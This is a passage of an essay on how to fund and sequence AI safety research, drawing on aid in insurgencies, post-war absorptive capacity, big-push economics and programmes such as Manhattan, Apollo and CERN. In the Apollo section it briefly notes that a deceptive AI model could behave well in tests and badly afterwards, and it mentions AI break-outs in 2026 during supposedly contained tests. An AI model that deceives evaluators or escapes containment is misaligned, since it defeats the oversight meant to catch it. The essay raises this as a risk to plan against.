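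Crost and colleagues suggest that the Iraqi projects avoided this because they were small and soldiers ran them alongside their own operations, so insurgents had little time to plan an attack. A civilian agency ran the Philippine programme, which was larger and gave insurgents months of warning. An earlier study based on newspaper reports found instead that the programme reduced violence in one of the country's conflicts. Crost and colleagues used the army's incident reports, which cover far more events.

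### An Afghan experiment with two readings

The best-designed test took place in Afghanistan. The $2 billion National Solidarity Program offered villages up to $60,000 for projects such as irrigation and roads if they elected a council of men and women. Between 2007 and 2011, researchers chose 250 of 500 villages at random to receive the programme and used the rest for comparison. They counted violent incidents within 15 kilometres of each village and surveyed nearly 14,000 people.

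Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2025), in *Can Development Programs Counter Insurgencies?*, report that the programme reduced violence and increased support for the government in the interior of the country, but increased violence near the Pakistani border. The American Economic Association's summary, *Development programs in war zones* (2025), attributes the difference to who was fighting. In the interior, most insurgents were local men who relied on their neighbours for food, shelter and intelligence, so they suffered when the neighbours came to like the government. Many border fighters came from outside and could retreat to Pakistan. They did not need the villagers' goodwill, so they could attack projects that the villagers valued.

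In an earlier paper, *Winning Hearts and Minds through Development*, the same economists reported that the programme improved attitudes and security in fairly secure regions but had no effect on either where there was already a lot of violence. That finding supports putting security first. In the later paper, however, initial violence does not explain the difference between the regions, which suggests that a donor should consider who the insurgents are before how many attacks there have been.

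The experiment assigned aid to villages at random, but it couldn't randomise which districts were near Pakistan, so it can't show that proximity was the cause. Only two of the ten districts were near Pakistan, and anything else they had in common could be the real cause.

*Aid as a Tool against Insurgency* (Sexton, 2016), another study of Afghanistan, supports the earlier reading. It uses partly random differences in how the United States administered its aid. Civilian aid reduced insurgent violence only in districts that pro-government forces already controlled, and significantly increased it in contested districts.

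The two readings are compatible if rebels need both a reason to attack a project and the means to do it. Government control takes away the means, and rebels who depend on the villagers have much less reason to attack a popular project, because they would lose support they need.

### What the studies show together

Zürcher's review looked for every study that could credibly separate the effect of aid from its causes. Out of 11,343 search results and some further references, 32 studies qualified, and they covered 34 distinct cases:

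| Effect of aid on violence | Cases |
|---|---|
| More violence | 14 |
| No effect | 8 |
| Less violence | 7 |
| More or less, depending on the circumstances | 5 |

A count like this gives a tiny effect the same weight as a large one, so it does not show that the average dollar of aid causes violence. More than half of the cases come from Iraq and Afghanistan. The research body 3ie, which published the review, gives a low confidence rating to an earlier version, *What Do We (Not) Know about Development Aid and Violence?* (Zurcher, 2017). *Foreign Aid and Local Conflict Dynamics in Africa* (Bitzer et al., 2025) adds that the studies are hard to compare because they cover different countries and periods.

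No kind of aid was reliably safe. In one Afghan study, health projects reduced violence while education projects increased it, perhaps because insurgents objected to teaching boys and girls together. A project's size may matter more than its purpose. Zürcher thinks small, simple projects run with the community offer less to steal than large ones with contractors and heavy machinery.

Theft is the other main way aid feeds a war. Insurgents can steal food or fuel and sell it, but they can also "tax" almost anything else. American trucking contractors in Afghanistan paid warlords large sums to protect their convoys, and builders charged similar payments to donors as overheads. An armed group that lives off a project may keep the district peaceful to keep the money coming. The donor then sees fewer attacks and wrongly concludes that the insurgents it is paying are getting weaker.

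### Pressure to spend

The American inspectors general for Iraq and Afghanistan studied the question as auditors. *Learning from Iraq* (2013), the Iraq inspector's final report, advised the government to begin rebuilding only after establishing enough security, and to start with small projects. This advice fits the statistical results well. The inspector also found that the American authority that governed Iraq in 2003 and 2004 at first tracked about $20 billion of spending in an Excel spreadsheet.

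Congress appropriated $148.2 billion for reconstruction in Afghanistan, according to Lawfare. In its final report, the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR, 2025) attributes losses of $26 billion to $29.2 billion, nearly a fifth of the money, to waste, fraud and abuse, according to Straight Arrow News' *US spent $145 billion rebuilding Afghanistan. Nearly $30 billion was wasted*. The inspector general also blames American alliances with corrupt strongmen, whose abuses helped the insurgents.

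An earlier report, SIGAR's *What We Need to Learn*, links the waste to rushing. Officials repeatedly underestimated how long the work would take, set unrealistic deadlines and rewarded fast spending, which made corruption worse. Insecurity added to the problem, because officials who can't safely visit a school can't check whether it has a roof or any pupils, even though they can still report how much was spent on it.

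Auditors look for failures and have no comparison group, so their reports can't show how much better a slower programme would have done. Some independent evidence on haste comes from Lee and Kendall's study of the American commanders' fund. According to Zürcher, the study found that money spent with little oversight in the last quarter of the financial year led to more violence.

Suppose a commander has $1 million left in September and knows of only $400,000 worth of good projects. If unspent money goes back to Washington and next year's budget shrinks to match, the commander will probably spend the other $600,000 on bad projects.

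### How much can a country absorb after a war?

Even without attacks or theft, a country may not have the people to use more money. *Aid, Policy and Growth in Post-Conflict Societies* (Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler, 2004) measured this by estimating how much extra growth came from extra aid in 17 countries that were in their first decade after a large civil war during the 1990s.

In the first three years of peace, the countries' absorptive capacity was no higher than normal for countries with similar incomes and policies. For the rest of the decade it was about twice the normal level. A likely reason is that the need for repairs is enormous from the start, but a government needs a few years to rebuild the ministries that plan and pay for them. This pattern implies that aid should rise after the first few years, but donors had tended to reduce it as the decade went on.

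Suppose a country can use $100 million a year for three years and $200 million a year for the next four, and anything above that does no good. A donor has $1.1 billion for the seven years:

| Schedule | Useful spending | Wasted |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million a year for three years, then $87.5 million | $650 million | $450 million |
| The same amount every year | $929 million | $171 million |
| $100 million a year for three years, then $200 million | $1.1 billion | Nothing |

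Real limits are less sharp, and some early needs can't wait. A shortage of engineers at the ministry of transport is no reason to delay food or police salaries until year four.

The finding is also fragile because it comes from seventeen countries, which is very few for an estimate that separates early years from late ones. The political scientists Astri Suhrke and Susan Woodward and the economist Espen Villanger argued in a detailed 2005 critique that the evidence was too weak to guide policy. The method also resembles that of a famous study that found aid works in countries with good policies. In 2004, Easterly, Levine and Roodman could not reproduce that result when they added more data.

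Capacity also depends partly on the aid itself. If a donor sends little money because a country has few accountants, and so pays for no training, it may find just as few accountants three years later. Collier and Hoeffler's result is a reason to delay the large construction budgets, but early spending on training could make those budgets useful.

### The case for a big push

Some economists think gradual increases can fail altogether. Paul Rosenstein-Rodan made the argument in 1943 with the example of a shoe factory. If it hires 20,000 unemployed people, they will spend only a little of their wages on shoes, and the factory may not find enough customers. But if many industries expand together, their workers buy one another's products. Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny turned this "big push" argument into a formal model in 1989.

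A simplified version has 100 industries with 100 workers each. Everyone works by hand, makes one unit a day and earns $1, and every unit sells for $1. People divide their spending equally among the industries. An owner can replace handwork in one industry with a factory, which needs 20 workers just to keep it running. Each additional worker makes two units a day. Factory workers demand $1.50 a day because they dislike the work.

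One factory on its own sells about 100 units. It needs 70 workers, who cost $105, so it loses about $5 a day. If all 100 industries build factories, each employs its full 100 workers, makes 160 units and pays $150 in wages. The $150 in wages and $10 in profit are exactly enough to buy the 160 units. The cases in between work out as follows:

| Factories built | Daily sales per industry | Daily profit per factory |
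|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | –$5 |
| 25 | 109 | –$3 |
| 50 | 120 | $0 |
| 75 | 136 | $4 |
| 100 | 160 | $10 |

A donor that pays for ten factories and waits to see whether they succeed will conclude that factories don't work. This result depends on the higher wage. Without it, a factory that lost money would make the community poorer and shrink the market for everyone else. Murphy and his co-authors also showed that a shared investment can have a similar effect. A railway may be profitable only if many factories use it, and the factories may be profitable only if there is a railway.

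Albert Hirschman rejected the big push in *The Strategy of Economic Development* (1958). He argued that a country able to plan and run so many new industries at once would not be poor. He thought poor countries most lacked the ability to make and carry out investment decisions. He preferred to start with a few industries that create pressure for others. A new steel mill, for example, gives other people a reason to open a mine or make tools.

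The factory example shows how serious this objection is. Suppose a donor pays for 60 factories, above the threshold of 50, but the country has only 20 people who can manage one. Forty factories stand idle, and the 20 that run each lose about $3 a day because too few others are paying factory wages. A push that exceeds the supply of managers can therefore fail completely, even if it funds enough factories to pass the threshold.

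William Easterly's objection was mainly about evidence. If poor countries were stuck below a threshold, they should have stagnated while others grew. In *Reliving the 1950s* (2006), he found little sign of this among the countries that were poorest in 1950. Sudden take-offs were rare, and he found no good evidence that large amounts of aid had caused them. Easterly also thinks central planners get too little feedback from the people they are trying to help, so they repeat mistakes that a smaller project would have revealed early. Investments may still depend on one another in some cases, but the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to fund everything at once.

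### What carries over to research

AI safety researchers are unlikely to be physically attacked, so the findings about violence apply to their work only where an outsider gains by stopping it or stealing its results.

The Philippine rebels attacked before the programme began because they wanted it to fail. A state that steals model weights instead wants the developer to succeed, and has most to gain once the weights exist. This is one more reason why theory and the training of researchers need not wait for the strongest defences.

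Rival governments might behave more like the rebels. If the United States announced a huge national AI project, China could speed up its own work years before the American project had its chips or staff. The United States would then face that reaction well before it got the project's benefits. It could reduce that risk by settling its plans and security before the announcement, though a rival might be more alarmed by discovering secret preparations than by an open plan.

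The peaceful districts that lived off aid are another reason not to judge a developer's security by how few thefts it has discovered.

Iraq's small projects are a less certain guide to funding AI safety research. Their success supports giving modest grants and using funders who know the subject, but the economists measured attacks prevented, and a cheap clinic that reduces violence in a district may still provide poor care. Some safety experiments also need a frontier model and can't be divided into $50,000 projects.

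The problem of year-end spending applies more easily to research funding, because governments everywhere work with annual budgets. A public research fund should be able to keep unspent money for the following year, so that its staff never have to choose between funding a weak proposal and accepting a smaller budget. Coefficient Giving has a similar arrangement with Resolution, in which part of the grant depends on recruitment.

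Collier and Hoeffler's advice to raise aid as capacity grows also makes sense for a research field that is short of experienced people. But a country at peace may recover some capacity without donors, as refugees come home and offices reopen. A research field gets new supervisors only if somebody trains them, so a funder that simply kept its budget low for three years would still face the shortage.

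There is a limited case for a big push when each research investment is useless without the others. Studying the internals of a dangerous model might require an isolated data centre, researchers cleared to work in it and a developer willing to supply the model. If each costs $10 million and all three together are worth $50 million, a funder gains $20 million by paying for all three but loses $10 million by paying for only one. Most alignment theory needs none of them and can grow one team at a time. Even for the data centre, a funder should be able to answer Hirschman's question of who would run it before ordering the chips.

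## In what order did large technology programmes build things?

A research programme often has to choose what to build before anyone knows what will work, whereas aid donors mostly pay for things that people already know how to build, such as roads and clinics. The large technology programmes of the last century faced the same problem as research programmes, and the table compares five of them. Its conversions to 2025 money are rough and use economy-wide prices.

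| Programme | Who controlled it | Cost then, and in 2025 money | Built first | Guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | US Army, with a committee of officers and scientists | $2.2 billion; about $32 billion | Several kinds of factory for bomb material | Nearly everything |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | NASA | $25.8 billion; about $190 billion | Launch sites, and spacecraft for practice flights | Very little |
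| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | Two US agencies, with a British charity and foreign partners | $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars (US share); about $6 billion | Maps, cheaper methods, small genomes | The DNA donors' identities |
| CERN, from 1954 | Member states, with one vote each | About 4.6 billion Swiss francs for its largest machine; just under 5 billion | A small, conventional accelerator | Almost nothing |
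| SEMATECH, from 1987 | Member companies, with a US defence agency | About $1 billion in five years; about $2.2 billion | A shared test factory | Each member's own manufacturing secrets |

### The Manhattan Project: several methods at once

An atomic bomb needs either uranium-235 or plutonium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, which is chemically identical to the rest, so engineers have to separate it by its slightly lower weight. Plutonium comes from a nuclear reactor, and in early 1942 nobody had built one.

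By May 1942 the scientists were considering three ways to separate uranium (gaseous diffusion, centrifuges and magnets) as well as the reactor. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), they found no clear front-runner, so they recommended pursuing all four as fast as possible. That November, officials cancelled the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing, and moved the other three to full-scale production without pilot plants.

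Suppose a planner has three methods, each of which takes two years to try and has an independent 50% chance of working. Trying one gives a 50% chance of success within two years, while trying all three at once gives an 87.5% chance. Trying them in turn is cheaper, because the planner can stop at the first success and pays for only 1.75 methods on average. Trying methods in parallel therefore makes sense when time is scarcer than money. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told its reactor scientists this, and added that even wrong decisions were better than none.

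Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing the plutonium works on 1 December 1942, the day before Enrico Fermi's experimental reactor in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction. He also had the magnet plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, built without a pilot plant. Its tanks leaked, welds failed and magnets short-circuited, and its first four production lines did not run together until April 1944, four months late. A pilot plant would have exposed many of these faults, but building one would also have taken months, so it is unclear whether Groves lost any time overall.

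No method of enriching uranium worked well enough alone, so Groves connected them, with one plant's slightly enriched uranium feeding the next. One of the plants used liquid thermal diffusion, which the government's uranium committee had dismissed in 1940. The physicist Philip Abelson had kept working on it for the Navy, outside the Manhattan Project, and Groves took it up after a letter from Robert Oppenheimer in April 1944. The plant cost less than $16 million, under 1% of the project's total, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. If one programme had controlled all uranium research, Abelson's work might well have ended in 1940. This is a good reason to leave some AI safety funding outside any coordinated programme.

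The Manhattan Project's parallel approaches were expensive because they required factories. Oak Ridge took 63% of the money and the plutonium works at Hanford took 21%, while Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, took only 4%, according to the blog Nuclear Secrecy. In alignment, a funder can afford to support many competing theories because the expense is mostly salaries. Retraining a frontier model in ten different ways would be much more expensive, more like building ten factories.

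The Manhattan Project's original cost estimate was about $148 million for 1942–44. Congress had little chance to question the overrun. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, congressional leaders in effect gave the War Department unlimited funding in February 1944 without learning what it was for.

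### What the secrecy achieved

In 1940 Vannevar Bush, who then oversaw the research, stopped American scientists from publishing on uranium. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov took the sudden silence as a clue and warned Stalin in April 1942. Soviet intelligence had already heard about the bomb from a source in Britain in September 1941, almost a year before the Army took over the project, according to the Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995).

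Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, though no German or Japanese spies did. Los Alamos National Laboratory now counts four Soviet spies at its own site, the last of whom became publicly known only in 2019. FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports that counterintelligence agents handled more than 1,500 cases in which secret information had reached unauthorised people. Yet the project's internal history, written in 1944, concluded that prompt action had stopped any substantial loss, according to Aftergood's *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (2014).

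The Department of Energy estimates that spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949, four years after the Americans, so without spying the American lead would have been at least five years. The historian John Earl Haynes, quoted in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies*, explains that the Soviets learned which approaches had failed and could avoid them.

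Soviet spies stole the design of the American atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to make its own uranium and plutonium. That meant building its own versions of Oak Ridge and Hanford, which had taken about 84% of the Manhattan Project's money. The project's security therefore delayed a rival even though it leaked. A single leak of model weights, by contrast, could give a rival most of what an AI developer had paid for.

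Haste and secrecy also weakened safety checks. Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the Chicago work, had Fermi's reactor built under a university sports stand without telling Groves or the scientific committee that oversaw him. When they found out, Groves and several scientists spent days checking that the chain reaction could not run out of control in a crowded city. They had the authority to stop the experiment, but they nearly learned of it too late to do so.

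### Apollo: practice before the landing

Apollo was far more expensive and far less secret. In May 1961, President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back safely before the decade was out. Congress funded the programme year by year. Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, puts the cost at $25.8 billion. He converts this to $309 billion in 2025 dollars using aerospace prices, which give a much higher figure than a general price index would. The Congressional Research Service used a figure of $19.4 billion, but Dreier says the data set it came from leaves out ground facilities, salaries and other overheads.

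Those overheads came early and were essential. New centres and launch sites cost more than $2.2 billion over the decade, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. NASA's own staff more than tripled in the first half of the 1960s. NASA built field capacity and hardware at the same time, with a budget that few research fields ever have.

Apollo astronauts would have to dock two spacecraft, work outside them and stay healthy for at least eight days, which planners then thought was the shortest possible round trip to the Moon. NASA created Project Gemini in late 1961 to practise this in Earth orbit. American Spacecraft's *Bridging the Technological Gap* describes how Gemini's ten crewed flights, in 1965 and 1966, met their goals. The cost rose from an estimated $350 million to more than $1 billion, but that was still only about 5% of Apollo's cost.

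Apollo's flights depended on Gemini's results, but contractors were already building Apollo's hardware while Gemini flew. This saved years, at the risk that a bad result would force them to rebuild something. Under a similar arrangement, an AI developer could build a secure data centre before finishing its safety tests, but would have to finish them before training the dangerous model there.

Apollo then had its own gates. *The Apollo flights* describes how the engineer Owen Maynard divided the journey into lettered missions, from an uncrewed test of the rocket (A) to the landing. NASA had to accomplish every mission, but each could take more than one flight. Because passing a gate depended on what the engineers had shown rather than on a fixed number of tests, NASA could move faster when things went well. After a successful uncrewed flight of the lunar lander in January 1968, it cancelled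 the second one.

The next decision was harder because the Saturn V rocket had shaken violently on its second flight, in April 1968. Two of its engines had also shut down early, and a third had failed to restart. Later that month NASA still decided that the third Saturn V would carry astronauts if engineers fixed the faults in time, and would otherwise fly without a crew. More than 1,000 engineers worked on the shaking alone, and tested their solution by firing the engines on the ground. That December the third Saturn V took three astronauts around the Moon.

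An extra test is worthwhile if *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than its cost, where *p* is the chance of a serious fault, *d* is the chance that the test reveals it and *L* is the loss if nobody finds it. Suppose an uncrewed test flight costs $200 million and would reveal half of all serious faults, and that a disaster would cost $10 billion. If the chance of a fault is 10%, the flight prevents an average loss of $500 million, so NASA should fly it. If ground tests have already cut that chance to 2%, the flight prevents an average loss of only $100 million, so NASA should skip it.

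*d* is the difficult number for alignment. A rocket engine runs the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but a deceptive AI model could behave well during a test and badly afterwards. If *d* is close to zero, the test is nearly useless, however large the possible loss.

Gates also protect only the steps that someone has identified as dangerous. In January 1967 a fire killed three Apollo astronauts during a launch-pad rehearsal that NASA had not classed as hazardous, because the rocket had no fuel in it. Several of the AI break-outs in 2026 also happened during tests that developers considered safely contained.

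### The Human Genome Project: tools first

The Human Genome Project set out to read the roughly three billion chemical letters, or bases, of human DNA. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy led the American part, the Wellcome Trust paid for much of the British part, and laboratories in France, Germany, Japan and China also took part.

In 1988 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, recommended spending about $200 million a year for 15 years on mapping and sequencing the human genome. It advised starting with maps and better technology instead of full-scale sequencing. Machines could read only a few hundred bases at a time, so researchers needed the landmarks on a map to work out where each fragment belonged. Reading a base also cost several dollars, and the first five-year plan aimed to cut that to less than 50 cents.

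At $5 a base, $200 million a year buys 40 million bases a year, and the whole human genome would take 75 years. If the project instead spent its first five years only on tools and cut the price to 50 cents, it could then read 400 million bases a year and finish 12.5 years after it started. If the tools only halved the price, the total would be 42.5 years. In practice, the laboratories improved their methods partly by reading smaller genomes. An international group finished yeast, with 12 million bases, in 1996, and another finished a small worm, with about 100 million, in 1998. Human sequencing reached full scale only in 1999, and by the end a finished base cost less than ten cents.

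Programmes build tools first when the main job is large and repetitive and the tools can make it much cheaper. Some AI safety work fits this description, such as testing thousands of model versions for the same fault. Inventing a theory of why models deceive does not, because no machine can do a known fraction of that work each day.

The project shared its data unusually fast. At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, the main laboratories agreed to publish new sequence data within about 24 hours, and they told one another which regions they planned to sequence. This prevented duplication and made it harder for anyone to patent the results. In 1998 a private company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the genome faster and sell access. The economist Heidi Williams found that genes Celera had held as private property for a year or two led to 20–30% less subsequent research and product development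 than comparable genes in the public project. Competition probably also helped, since the public laboratories sped up after Celera's announcement. They finished in April 2003, two years ahead of schedule.

The two American agencies set aside 3–5% of their genome budgets for research on ethical, legal and social questions, such as whether insurers should see genetic tests. Over the whole project that would be roughly $80–135 million. Because the funding was a share of each year's budget, it grew with the project, unlike OpenAI's promise of 20% of the compute it had already secured. But the researchers who received it could only study and advise, not stop the sequencing, so it is a precedent only for funding safety work.

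### CERN: shared machines and open results

CERN had no single goal to finish, so its founders had to design it to last. Twelve European governments signed its convention in 1953. Each member contributes according to its average national income over recent years, and originally none had to pay more than a quarter of the total. Germany now pays about a fifth of the budget but has one vote on the governing council, like every other member. Such a formula ends most arguments over who pays, but the largest contributors must trust the others not to outvote them.

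CERN first built a modest accelerator, which started in 1957, so that physicists could run experiments while engineers worked on a far more ambitious one. The engineers took a risk by designing the second machine around a new method of focusing particle beams, which they had learned from an American laboratory. That machine started in 1959 and still feeds particles into its successors, including the Large Hadron Collider.

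When the Large Hadron Collider started in 2008, a faulty electrical connection damaged dozens of its magnets within days. CERN took a year to repair the collider, then ran it at half its planned energy and raised the energy in steps as it gained confidence in the machine. A developer could similarly release a new AI model with few permissions and add more as confidence in the model grows.

CERN's convention requires it to "have no concern with work for military requirements" and to publish its results or make them generally available. Publishing is easy in particle physics because a rival can't do much harm with knowledge of a new particle. Proposals for a "CERN for AI" can copy the payment formula and the practice of building machines step by step, but they can't apply the publication rule to the weights of a dangerous model.

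Open science did not keep politics out altogether. After Russia invaded Ukraine, CERN let its agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes lapse in 2024, though it still works with an international institute near Moscow. Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues (2025), in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities*, say that CERN lost knowledge as a result and that some of the excluded scientists became so bitter that they might turn to military work. They do not show that any of these scientists have, and they belong to a forum that campaigns against such exclusions.

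### SEMATECH: rivals who changed their plan

SEMATECH is the closest of the five to today's AI industry, because private competitors owned the technology. In 1987, 14 American chip makers, worried about Japanese competition, agreed to research manufacturing together. Each paid 1% of its chip revenue, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. The defence research agency DARPA matched this with about $100 million a year. Many of the staff were engineers on loan from the members, so they took what they learned back to their employers.

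SEMATECH's members first planned to develop advanced manufacturing processes together in a shared factory in Austin, Texas. But they competed on these processes, and companies with good ones did not want to reveal them. Within a few years SEMATECH moved most of its effort to helping the American suppliers that sold equipment to all its members. Better equipment helped every member, and none had to reveal its own processes. AI developers might similarly find it easier to pay jointly for secure chips, monitoring software and test methods than to share how they train their models.

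American chip makers regained their lead in world sales in the early 1990s, but SEMATECH's role is disputed, because Japan's economy was slowing and Intel was doing extremely well with microprocessors. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that membership lowered the companies' own research spending by about 9%, or $300 million a year, which suggests the members stopped duplicating one another's work. If AI developers pooled their safety research and each then cut its own, nothing would be lost as long as they had all been running the same experiments, but if they cut work that nobody else was doing, the public money would only have replaced private money.

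SEMATECH's membership was also less stable than CERN's. Three companies had left by the mid-1990s, and a smaller chip maker, Cypress, complained that SEMATECH mainly served the large ones. SEMATECH gave up federal money after 1996 and later admitted foreign companies. Because DARPA's support was always temporary, the members had a reason to choose work that they would eventually pay for themselves. Choosing work this way is sensible for chip equipment but could be a mistake for alignment research, because the benefits of alignment research go largely to people outside the industry.

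### How far do the comparisons hold?

Four of these programmes are famous because they succeeded, and SEMATECH is at least widely admired, so together they make large programmes look more likely to succeed than they are. A Congressional Research Service report also covers American research on energy technology after the 1973 oil crisis, which most people consider less successful than Apollo. That research cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars over 35 years, more than the report's figure of $98 billion for Apollo.

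According to the report, the Manhattan Project and Apollo differed from energy research in two ways. Each had one concrete goal, while energy research had to provide supplies that were diverse, clean and commercially viable, aims that sometimes conflicted. The government was also the customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket, whereas private companies and households had to choose to buy new energy technology. Alignment looks more like energy research in both ways, because developers want models that are safe, useful and cheap, and a safety method protects people only once developers adopt it.

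A measurable endpoint also helps managers decide which projects to drop. Groves's scientists could weigh the uranium-235 that each plant produced, and a biologist could check a stretch of DNA by sequencing it again. Alignment has no such measure, so a director comparing ten projects may keep the ones with the most impressive demonstrations and close the one with the right approach. Apollo's methods are much better suited to the supporting work that does have a clear endpoint, such as building an isolated data centre or writing a program with a machine-checked proof.

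A clear goal can also be dangerous, because a programme may keep pursuing it after the original reason has gone. The Manhattan Project began because scientists feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had good evidence that Germany was not close to building one, but the work continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left because of that evidence. The same could happen to a national AI project set up to beat China.

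More money would not remove these differences. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4% of American national output in their most expensive year, a share that would be roughly $125 billion today. In AI, unlike in spaceflight in 1961, companies already own the best laboratories and sell what they produce. Groves persuaded DuPont to build the plutonium works for its costs plus one dollar, to stay out of the bomb business after the war and to offer the government all the patents. DuPont could agree because explosives and plutonium were a sideline it was happy to leave. Frontier AI is the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic, so Hammond's plan at the Foundation for American Innovation relies on compelling the companies to take part.
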